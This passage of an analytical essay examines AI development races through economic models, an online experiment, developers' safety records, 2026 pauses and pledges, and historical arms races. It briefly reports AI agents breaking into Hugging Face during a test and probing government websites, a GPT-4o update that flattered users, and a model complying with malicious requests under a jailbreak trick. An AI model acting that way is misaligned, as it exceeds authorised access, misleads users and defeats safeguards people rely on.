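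In their model, safety research can also make a race more dangerous. In an example with low enmity, the follower always deploys if its best technology has less than a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, it can be persuaded to hold back. Reducing the risk from 18% to 16% could raise the overall chance of disaster, because a follower that was waiting would now deploy. Larger improvements would eventually outweigh this effect. Lower enmity never increases the danger, so Google's stake in Anthropic may make the race safer. Google has less reason to take risks to beat a company whose success also makes it money.

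### Rushing, or letting someone else go first

A company can also let a rival test the market first, an option these models mostly leave out. In the working paper *AI Safety and Competition* (May 2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci study two companies that can each deploy a new AI product now or later. Nobody knows yet whether the product is safe. A company that deploys early finds out by experience and gains a larger share of the later market, while one that waits can run its own tests and watch its rival.

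Here is an example with made-up numbers. Both companies use the same technology, which has a 70% chance of being safe. A safe product earns 10 in total in each of two periods, while an unsafe one costs 30 in damages and is then withdrawn. If both companies deploy early, they split the profit or damages equally. If only one does, it later keeps 80% of the market. A company that waits has a perfect test before the second period. Its expected profit is then:

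| | Rival waits | Rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Company deploys early | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Each company earns more by deploying early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and expect 2.5 each, although they would have earned 3.5 each by waiting for the test. The fear of being second is enough to make them rush, even though neither started behind.

If the early company keeps only 60% of the later market, a company whose rival goes first expects 2.8 from waiting and 2.5 from joining in, so it waits and lets the rival take the risk. Choi and colleagues find that this free-riding can leave fewer companies deploying early than would maximize their combined profit. That may still be good for the public, who would bear much of the damage from an unsafe product. As the risk increases in their model, companies go from rushing, to waiting for one another, to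 all staying out.

The rush is more likely when being first brings a large advantage and when the companies' technologies are similar. With similar technologies, if one is safe, the other probably is too, so a company that waits is likely to face a strong competitor. AI developers use similar methods, but their customers switch easily, which weakens the advantage of being first and makes coming second more attractive. Followers therefore have a reason to wait and let the leader's customers find the faults.

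Waiting works less well if the disaster would be permanent, because the follower could not learn from it and profit later. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies such a race and finds that once there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit a company even if it quit, whereas competing gives it a chance to win.

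The discouragement effect is weaker here because a follower that quits gives up its chance of the prize and still faces the danger, whereas quitting an ordinary race avoids the costs of losing. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* adds that as more companies enter, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. A lead that drove some of them out could therefore make the others more careful. But when there are few competitors, giving each more resources can improve safety, so a shortage of compute among followers would not necessarily help.

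### An experiment with 338 players

These models assume calculating competitors. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave by pairing online participants at random and asking each to play a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Playing Unsafe also earned more points right away. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and left its rival with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

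A winner who had made unsafe moves could suffer a "setback" and lose all the points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The same rule applied to players who tied, but not to losers.

The temptation is easiest to see in a race of nine rounds, the expected length. The table shows a player's average earnings.

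| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against an always-safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Even at the highest risk, a single unsafe move is very profitable if the rival stays safe. If both players keep trying to get ahead this way, they can end up with almost nothing.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and both failed. They expected players to act more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not.

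The researchers added the 10% group later because, based on a revised model, they expected a lower risk to make a clearer difference. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other two groups. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite result, but the paper's own figures show this one.) People did respond to risk, but they took a lot of it even when the maximum was 90%.

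The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player was more likely to switch to Unsafe the further behind it was. By the main estimate, if a player level with its rival would choose Unsafe half the time, a player one step behind would choose it about 57% of the time.

This evidence is weak. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were really none, is 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. Excluding players' first moves raises it to 0.113, which is not significant. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of position changes direction. In a simpler analysis that ignores the combination of moves in the previous round, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was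 not significant either.

Unsafe moves put players ahead, so someone who likes to play Unsafe will often be leading. This is one reason it is hard to separate the effect of leading from the player's existing taste for risk. A cleaner experiment would give some players a head start at random and check whether they took more or fewer risks than the others.

The rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This result was strong in the paper's main analyses but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in the preregistered analysis, and the researchers caution that it does not prove cause and effect. If the result holds up, a careless leader could prompt followers to take risks they might otherwise have avoided.

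The experiment also leaves out the harm that AI disasters would do to others, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The players were members of the public competing for a couple of pounds over a few minutes, with no regulator, reputation or safety team. Han received funding for the project from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, but the paper reports its failed predictions.

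### The safety records of leaders and followers

The Future of Life Institute also grades AI developers on their safety practices, using a panel of outside experts. Its AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave these overall grades:

| Developer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba | D− |

The three developers at the frontier got better grades than the five behind them. That fits the idea that followers cut corners, but grades from a single point in time cannot show that falling behind was the cause. The leaders also had more money and larger safety teams, although lack of money cannot explain every low grade, since Meta was one of the richest companies in the world. The leaders' models were more dangerous too, which gave them more reason to take precautions. The index also relies heavily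 on what companies disclose, which puts developers that publish little at a disadvantage.

Tests of the models also show a difference. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The center has an interest in promoting American AI, but the gap is large. DeepSeek had also published the model's parameters, so it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded or add safeguards to them.

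Comparing one company before and after it fell behind is more informative. Google announced a chatbot model called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the general public, partly because of concerns about safety and accuracy. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to release a rival called Bard. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that some employees who tested Bard had begged the company not to launch it, and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard was not ready. Google was a capable follower with a lot to lose, much like the follower that takes risks in the model by Stafford and his co-authors. But ChatGPT had shown that the public would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes, which gave Google another reason to release its own.

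xAI's record is similar. In July 2025, its Grok chatbot praised Hitler in public posts. The company launched a more powerful model, Grok 4, the next day and did not publish a safety report on it until August.

Leaders have had serious incidents as well. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Because capable models attract skilled attackers, a leader with better safeguards than its followers can still do more damage when those safeguards fail.

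OpenAI has also appeared to rush. The Washington Post reported that in May 2024 OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff. It had lost first place on Epoch AI's index less than three months earlier, and it launched the model the day before Google's annual conference. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in trials liked it, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI had close rivals on both occasions, and *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that a leader with close rivals will take the most risk.

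## Can a leader slow down without being overtaken?

A developer with a comfortable lead could use it to improve safety. It could pause for a few months, study the model it already has, fix the problems it finds and start again while still in front. But followers might use the pause to catch up and take the lead. If the new leader were less careful, the pause would not have made anyone safer.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival and all developers normally move at the same speed. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up after six months. At half speed the lead lasts 12 months, and at three-quarters speed it lasts 24. In every case, the leader is six months behind its original schedule when the rival catches up. A leader acting alone can therefore delay its work by no more than the length of its lead without being overtaken, however gradually it slows down.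 To delay longer, it needs its rivals to slow down too.

### When two rivals would slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms can each change speed at any moment, anywhere from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed fraction of top speed whatever the firms do. There is no danger while both firms' technology stays at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm goes above it, both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Because the technology already exists, pausing does not end the risk until the safety threshold catches up.

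A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The first effect is stronger, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh compare constant racing with a pacing strategy that has three rules:

- A firm that is behind always races.
- A firm that is ahead may race on to a point of its choosing. It then pauses until safety or its rival catches up.
- Firms that are level on the threshold advance together at the speed of safety. If they are level a little above it, both pause. If they are far above it, both race, because the wait would be too long.

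A leader that follows these rules may lose its whole lead, but the follower stops racing when it draws level.

Here is an example in which the danger is the same at every point above the threshold. Both firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.2 a year. If both race, their profits grow at a net rate of 0.1 a year. Safety advances at half of top speed, so if both keep pace with it, their profits grow at only 0.05 a year but they face no danger. As a multiple of its current yearly profit, each firm is then worth

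1 / (0.2 − 0.1 + hazard) if both race, and 1 / (0.2 − 0.05) = 6.7 if both pace.

The two are equal at a yearly hazard of 0.05, or about a 5% chance of disaster each year. Above that, joint pacing is better for both firms.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in their model, pacing also becomes an equilibrium at exactly the same hazard, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own behaviour. The comparison of payoffs does not establish this by itself, because two firms may both prefer a truce and still each have a reason to break it. In this model, a firm that broke away would have its rival racing right behind it, so it would only exchange the payoff from pacing for the payoff from a race.

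Racing can remain an equilibrium at hazards well above that point. The upper cutoff depends on how much a firm gains from its own progress alone. If a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.3 and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 0.2, racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches 0.15.

| Yearly hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Strategies that are equilibria |
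|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.3 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.06 | 6.3 | 6.7 | Both |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Both |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the usual comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But in the middle two rows of the table, a firm wants to pace if it expects its rival to pace and to race if it expects its rival to race, so trust could be enough to change the outcome.

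In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down on the threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the firm earns 0.340 in total, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. By the same formulas, it earns 0.370 if the rival stops after catching up. Slowing down therefore lowers the leader's earnings by 1.5% in the first case and raises them by 7% in the second, so the leader should try it if it sees more than about a 17% chance that the rival will stop. The example favours slowing down because the lead is small and the leader can see at once what its rival does.

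### What rivals cannot see

The truce is weaker if a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, and the rival doesn't know about the model until it is deployed. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag. The rival starts racing once it finds out, but it can never reverse the first firm's gain because both have the same top speed.

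With the numbers above, pacing survives a lag of up to about eight months if the hazard is 0.06, and up to about four years if it is 0.10. Anthropic had kept the first of its unreleased models for about three months when METR reported on them. A lag that long would end pacing only if the hazard were barely above 0.05, so secrecy is most damaging when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can see its unreleased models, could shorten or remove the lag.

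In this version of the model, a system creates no danger until its developer deploys it, which is a doubtful assumption for AI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems. If unreleased systems are dangerous too, racing in secret is less attractive than the model implies.

### One developer's restraint against a rule for all

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a breach by speeding up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models developers that each choose one pace and keep to it. Three equal developers race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. They share the risk of a catastrophe, and the earlier a developer finishes, the better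 its odds of winning a commercial prize.

Racing developers cover this distance in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. These figures depend on several assumptions:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of the race at full speed | 18 months |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% |
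| Compute each racing developer spends on capability research | 50% |
| Compute each spends on safety research | 5% |
| Growth of each developer's compute | Doubles every six months |
| Prize for commercial leadership | Half of what all three stand to gain |

The first two come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan took the 18 months as an input and adjusted the advantage of finishing early until racing developers would choose to finish in that time. Only the 69 months is a result, and to reach it the rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute, close to a ban. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the race would take 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

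Gan also tried a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which the common rule cuts to about 4%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, he can no longer use the model to explain why developers would race as fast as he assumes. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers he cites are 5% to 10%, though the researchers were not estimating the risk of a full-speed race. The calibration is therefore most useful to people who already think the danger is high.

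Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. By Gan's formulas, the restrained developer would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to about 1%.

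In this model, a race between two developers would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, so a lead that drove one of the three developers out would make the race slower and safer. But the developers all start level, so the model does not show how one that was already ahead would behave. The models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh differ on voluntary restraint mainly because Gan's developers cannot respond to one another during the race. Real developers can respond if they find out in time what their rivals are doing.

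### Should the follower stop first?

A follower might do better by pausing before the leader does, which some people call a "pause from behind". If it is going to lose anyway, it may prefer to lose to a rival that has had time to be careful.

Suppose a follower values its own victory at 1, a rival's victory at 0.5 and a loss of control over AI at 0. If both sides race, the chance of losing control is 20%. If the follower stops and the leader uses the time for safety work, the chance falls to 10%. A follower that is certain to lose expects 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 from racing and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from stopping. It should still stop if racing would give it up to a 12.5% chance of winning.

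The argument depends on several conditions:

- The follower has almost no chance of winning.
- Second place is worth so little that stopping gives up nothing important.
- The follower would rather see its rival win than see AI escape human control.
- The leader can verify that the follower has stopped and would notice if it started again.
- The leader's advantage is large enough for it to pause, resume and still win.

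If there are several followers, all of them have to stop. AI developers do not currently meet these conditions. Followers earn money from their models, the leading American companies are close together, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a company is training a new model. The idea also gives no reason to widen a lead on purpose. If a leader raced ahead to make its rivals' position hopeless and they still refused to stop, it would have made the world more dangerous.

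Fudenberg and Koh give the follower the opposite advice. In their pacing strategy, the leader waits for its rival to draw level, so a slow follower would lengthen the wait and make pausing less attractive. The advice differs because their leader gives up first place for a safe market that it shares with its rival, while the case for the follower pausing assumes that the leader intends to win.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

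Anthropic's promises to pause have depended on its position and on what its rivals do. Its safety policy of February 2026 dropped an earlier commitment to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and tied pausing to having a significant lead. That makes strategic sense, since only a developer that is well ahead can pause for long and stay ahead. But the median lead on Epoch AI's index had been about seven weeks, so the condition would rarely hold if "significant" means several months. In a later statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Neither promise would apply if Anthropic had close rivals that kept racing.

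OpenAI has paused after accidents. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reports. The Associated Press reported another pause in September, after agents had probed American government websites. Both pauses were responses to particular failures, not decisions to give up part of a lead.

For a few weeks in August, all the frontier AI developers seemed to slow down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared them to race drivers slowing down behind a safety car, although the companies had no formal agreement. Two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days of each other. The lull may only have been a gap between releases while research continued as usual.

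Rivals kept releasing models during each of the main slowdowns:

| Developer and period | What it held back | What rivals released |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Release of its Mythos model | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April |
| OpenAI, from July | Parts of its frontier training | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 in November |

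The first case is the best evidence that restraint shrinks a developer's lead. Amodei wrote on X in October that holding Mythos back had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. This is his estimate of his own company's loss. Anthropic and OpenAI both stayed at the frontier after their slowdowns, so a short pause does not seem to make a developer fall behind it. But neither has stopped all its work or paused for a year.

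### Amodei's extra year or two

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they argued that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Amodei thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety. He did not propose halting training.

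No company has a lead that long. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei's next essay put the usual gap between the leading American developers at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months. One company could therefore slow down for a few months without being overtaken, and all the American companies together could slow down for about a year at most. A second year would require either China's cooperation or a longer American lead. Amodei wants to pursue both. He supports talks with China and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, tighter limits on chips and distillation.

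Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no developer had solved enough safety problems to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

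### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic then postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic says that no accident prompted the delay and that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

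A delay this short should not hurt a leader much. In Gan's calibration, finishing six weeks late would lower one developer's chance of the prize from 33% to about 31%. We can't tell yet whether the delay has hurt Anthropic, because a delay in pretraining shows up only when the finished model comes out late. Google, meanwhile, has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check the new one. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, shortly before its shares began trading. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Investors evidently did not see six weeks as a serious loss, since Anthropic's shares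 rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, though index funds were also buying them that day. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some customers were more worried about the earlier pledges.

Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait has a larger proportional effect when progress is faster. If each generation takes six months to build, a 90-day wait extends that to about nine months. If AI cut the build time to one month, the same wait would extend it to about four months, quadrupling it. Researchers could keep using older models during the wait, so research would continue, but the rule would limit how quickly new models could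 help build their successors.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. Both companies now support some kind of limit, but a limit on capability might not slow a developer still below it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits a tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company believes a leader has the most influence over its rivals' safety practices, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that a company can set an example from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason to doubt the strategy. If a developer can set an example from second place, racing for first to set one may do more harm by speeding up rivals than good by making them careful.

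### Does slowing down together protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the leaders want limits to keep competitors out. According to The AI Daily Brief, one of the first objections to the July letter was "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a similar charge against Amodei's November proposals. He argues that regulating companies that can afford large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut everyone else out.

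The suspicion has a sound economic basis, because companies can profit from slowing down together even if AI is perfectly safe. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, two equal companies each spent 25 and expected a profit of 25. If both agreed to halve their spending, each would still have an even chance of winning, and its expected profit would rise to 37.5. A company's support for a common limit is therefore weak evidence that it fears a disaster. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

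Whether a limit protects the leaders depends on whom it slows down. A limit only on models beyond the current frontier would let followers catch up, and the leaders would lose their advantage, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. A limit that slowed everyone equally would preserve the ranking. Expensive audits and paperwork could also keep out small companies. Exempting small companies would help, but a growing developer would then face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders.

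The companies' lobbying does not fully fit either view. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. The accusation casts doubt on OpenAI's calls for restraint, but a company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would have had reason to welcome the audits. Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly prevent states from passing stricter rules, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Those positions would be expensive for Anthropic if Congress adopted them.

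Competition law is meant to stop companies from agreeing to compete less, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that American antitrust policy could allow joint safety work without abandoning its main principles. Gan would treat agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he says his model does not prove that an exemption would be harmless. That distinction is hard to maintain in AI, because slower research makes customers wait longer for better products and lets companies keep selling older models.

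Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests an approach that would raise fewer antitrust problems. If the danger is high enough and companies can see one another's progress, each may choose to slow down without an agreement on speed. Governments could require companies to admit evaluators and report on their unreleased models, but let them set their own pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, the same companies might also keep racing, unless the danger were so high that racing no longer benefited them.

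## Do states stop competing when one is far ahead?

Governments sometimes stay in races that a company would abandon. In 1945, the Soviet government made building an atomic bomb a top priority, even though the United States already had one and the Second World War had just killed about 27 million Soviet people. Other governments have given up. Before the First World War, Germany spent more than a decade building a battle fleet to challenge Britain's, then accepted that Britain would stay ahead.

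### Why a state may refuse to quit

A company that quits a race can put its money elsewhere, but a state that quits may still be at the mercy of whoever wins. Suppose a state loses *L* if its rival wins, whether or not it competed. In the symbols of the condition given at the beginning, it should stay in the race if

*p* × (*V* + *L*) > *C*.

Suppose a follower must spend 20 for a 5% chance at a prize worth 100. A company would quit, because its expected winnings are only 5. A state that would lose 500 if its rival won would keep competing, because winning is worth 600 to it, and 5% of that is 30.

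A government's choice therefore depends on what it expects to happen if it loses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of whether self-interest could lead countries to stop developing superintelligence, allows for a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the loser remains safe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the opposite fear, "trampling", in which the United States would use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. The more a government expects a safe loss, the more it should behave like a company.

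Governments can also pay for a race with taxes and borrowing, without ever making a profit. And unlike a company, a state that cannot catch up can use force. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

### The American nuclear monopoly

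The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Soviet scientists had been running a small bomb project since 1943. According to David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Stalin made the project a top priority only after Hiroshima, which he believed had upset the balance of power. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. In 1948, American intelligence had thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953.

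Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed its design to the Soviet Union, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Holloway estimates that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952. Spying therefore shortened the American monopoly by two or three years, but it does not explain why Stalin chose to compete.

A better explanation is that the Soviet Union did not need to catch up. Stafford and Trager (2022, *The IAEA Solution*) note that a nuclear weapons program is worth little until it produces a weapon, which changes the state's power at once. Once a state can destroy most of its enemy, more weapons add much less. A few Soviet bombs were therefore valuable even if the United States had hundreds, and the United States could not cancel their value by building more.

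The monopoly also gave the United States less power than it might seem. The country had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, while the Soviet army was the strongest in Europe. Some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb, as the historian Marc Trachtenberg describes in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), but President Truman did not attack.

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Britain and France wanted status and doubted that the United States would always risk its own cities to defend them. As American allies, they were not afraid of losing to the United States. China continued its program after the Soviet Union withdrew its help and through a famine that killed tens of millions of people. When China first tested a bomb, the United States had nearly 30,000 warheads.

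### Germany's retreat at sea

Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed Germany's naval expansion from 1897, wanted a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's, large enough that Britain could defeat it only by losing so many ships that other navies would then threaten Britain. In 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made older ones obsolete. This looked like a chance for Germany to overtake Britain, because much of Britain's lead consisted of older ships.

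Germany began ordering four large modern warships (dreadnoughts) a year in 1908, and Britain responded by ordering eight in 1909. By 1912, Germany had cut its planned rate to two a year, and a new navy law added only three battleships. Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the British navy, announced that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany and build two for every extra one that Germany ordered. In February 1913, his German counterpart, Alfred von Tirpitz, told a parliamentary committee that he could accept that ratio of 16 to 10.

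Money was one reason. Germany's member states kept most direct taxes for themselves, so the central government relied on borrowing and taxes on goods. A fight over new taxes helped bring down the chancellor in 1909. Germany also had to pay for an army that might have to fight France and Russia together. According to Holger Herwig's *"Luxury" Fleet* (1980), naval spending fell from more than half of army spending in 1911 to about a third in 1913.

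Britain also had more at stake than Germany. It imported most of its food, so losing control of the sea could have starved it into surrender, while the greatest threat to Germany was on land. Churchill made this argument in 1912, when he called the German navy "more in the nature of a luxury". This fits Vickers's result that a competitor can drive out its rival by valuing the prize more.

After retreating from the naval race, Germany kept building battleships, but at a slower pace. The retreat did not prevent war in 1914, and during the war Germany turned to submarines, which could attack British trade without having to defeat the British fleet.

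| | Soviet bomb, 1945–1949 | German battle fleet, 1898–1912 |
|---|---|---|
| What the follower needed | A few working bombs | A fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's |
| Danger of staying behind | Nuclear attack or blackmail with no means of reply | Weakness at sea, but not invasion |
| Value of copying | Stolen designs saved years | Knowing how to build a battleship did not make it cheap |
| Other demands | Rebuilding the country, which a dictator could postpone | An army facing two enemies |
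| Leader's best reply | None that removed the value of the first bombs | Build more battleships |

We can't tell from two cases which difference mattered most. As with the bomb, a follower in AI can learn a lot from the leader, but as with battleships, the leader can keep building something better. If a state can defend itself with AI that is somewhat worse than its rival's, it has reason to keep competing even when it is far behind. If only the best system counts, a state that is short of money or chips might eventually stop competing, as Germany did.

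### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A state that cannot catch up might instead stop the leader. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later took charge of Meta's AI laboratory, proposed this kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear attack during the Cold War. Here the followers deter the leader:

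1. A government concludes that a rival with sole control of superintelligence could dominate it.
2. It watches the rival's laboratories and data centres for signs that this is close.
3. It prepares to disrupt the project, first with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, if those fail, with physical attacks on data centres or their power supplies.
4. It makes clear which projects it would attack and how far it would go, so that an attack does not turn into a general war.
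5. The rival expects the sabotage and does not attempt to dominate.

The third step is plausible. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that security at most laboratories is poor, and that a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A reply posted under an article by two critics adds that stealing the leader's model also works, because it narrows the gap without destroying anything.

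Whether a government would dare to attack is less certain. Let *d* be the chance that the leader's project would end in domination if left alone, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop it, and *w* the chance that sabotage would start a war. If domination would cost the follower *D* and war would cost it *W*, sabotage makes sense when

*s* × *d* × *D* > *w* × *W*.

Suppose domination costs 100 and war costs 200. The table shows how the main objections affect the decision, using made-up probabilities.

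| Situation | Chance of domination | Chance sabotage works | Chance of war | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The follower sees the danger and can strike | 50% | 60% | 10% | 30 | 20 |
| It doubts that the danger is real | 20% | 60% | 10% | 12 | 20 |
| The leader has protected its data centres | 50% | 30% | 10% | 15 | 20 |
| The leader has threatened to retaliate | 50% | 60% | 20% | 30 | 40 |

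The follower should attack only in the first row. In the others, the leader has little reason to believe the threat.

### Would rivals see the danger in time?

Nuclear deterrence depends on an attack being unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI progress has no equally clear event. If a leader moves towards superintelligence in small steps, its rival has to choose one of them as the reason to risk a war, even though each step looks much like the last.

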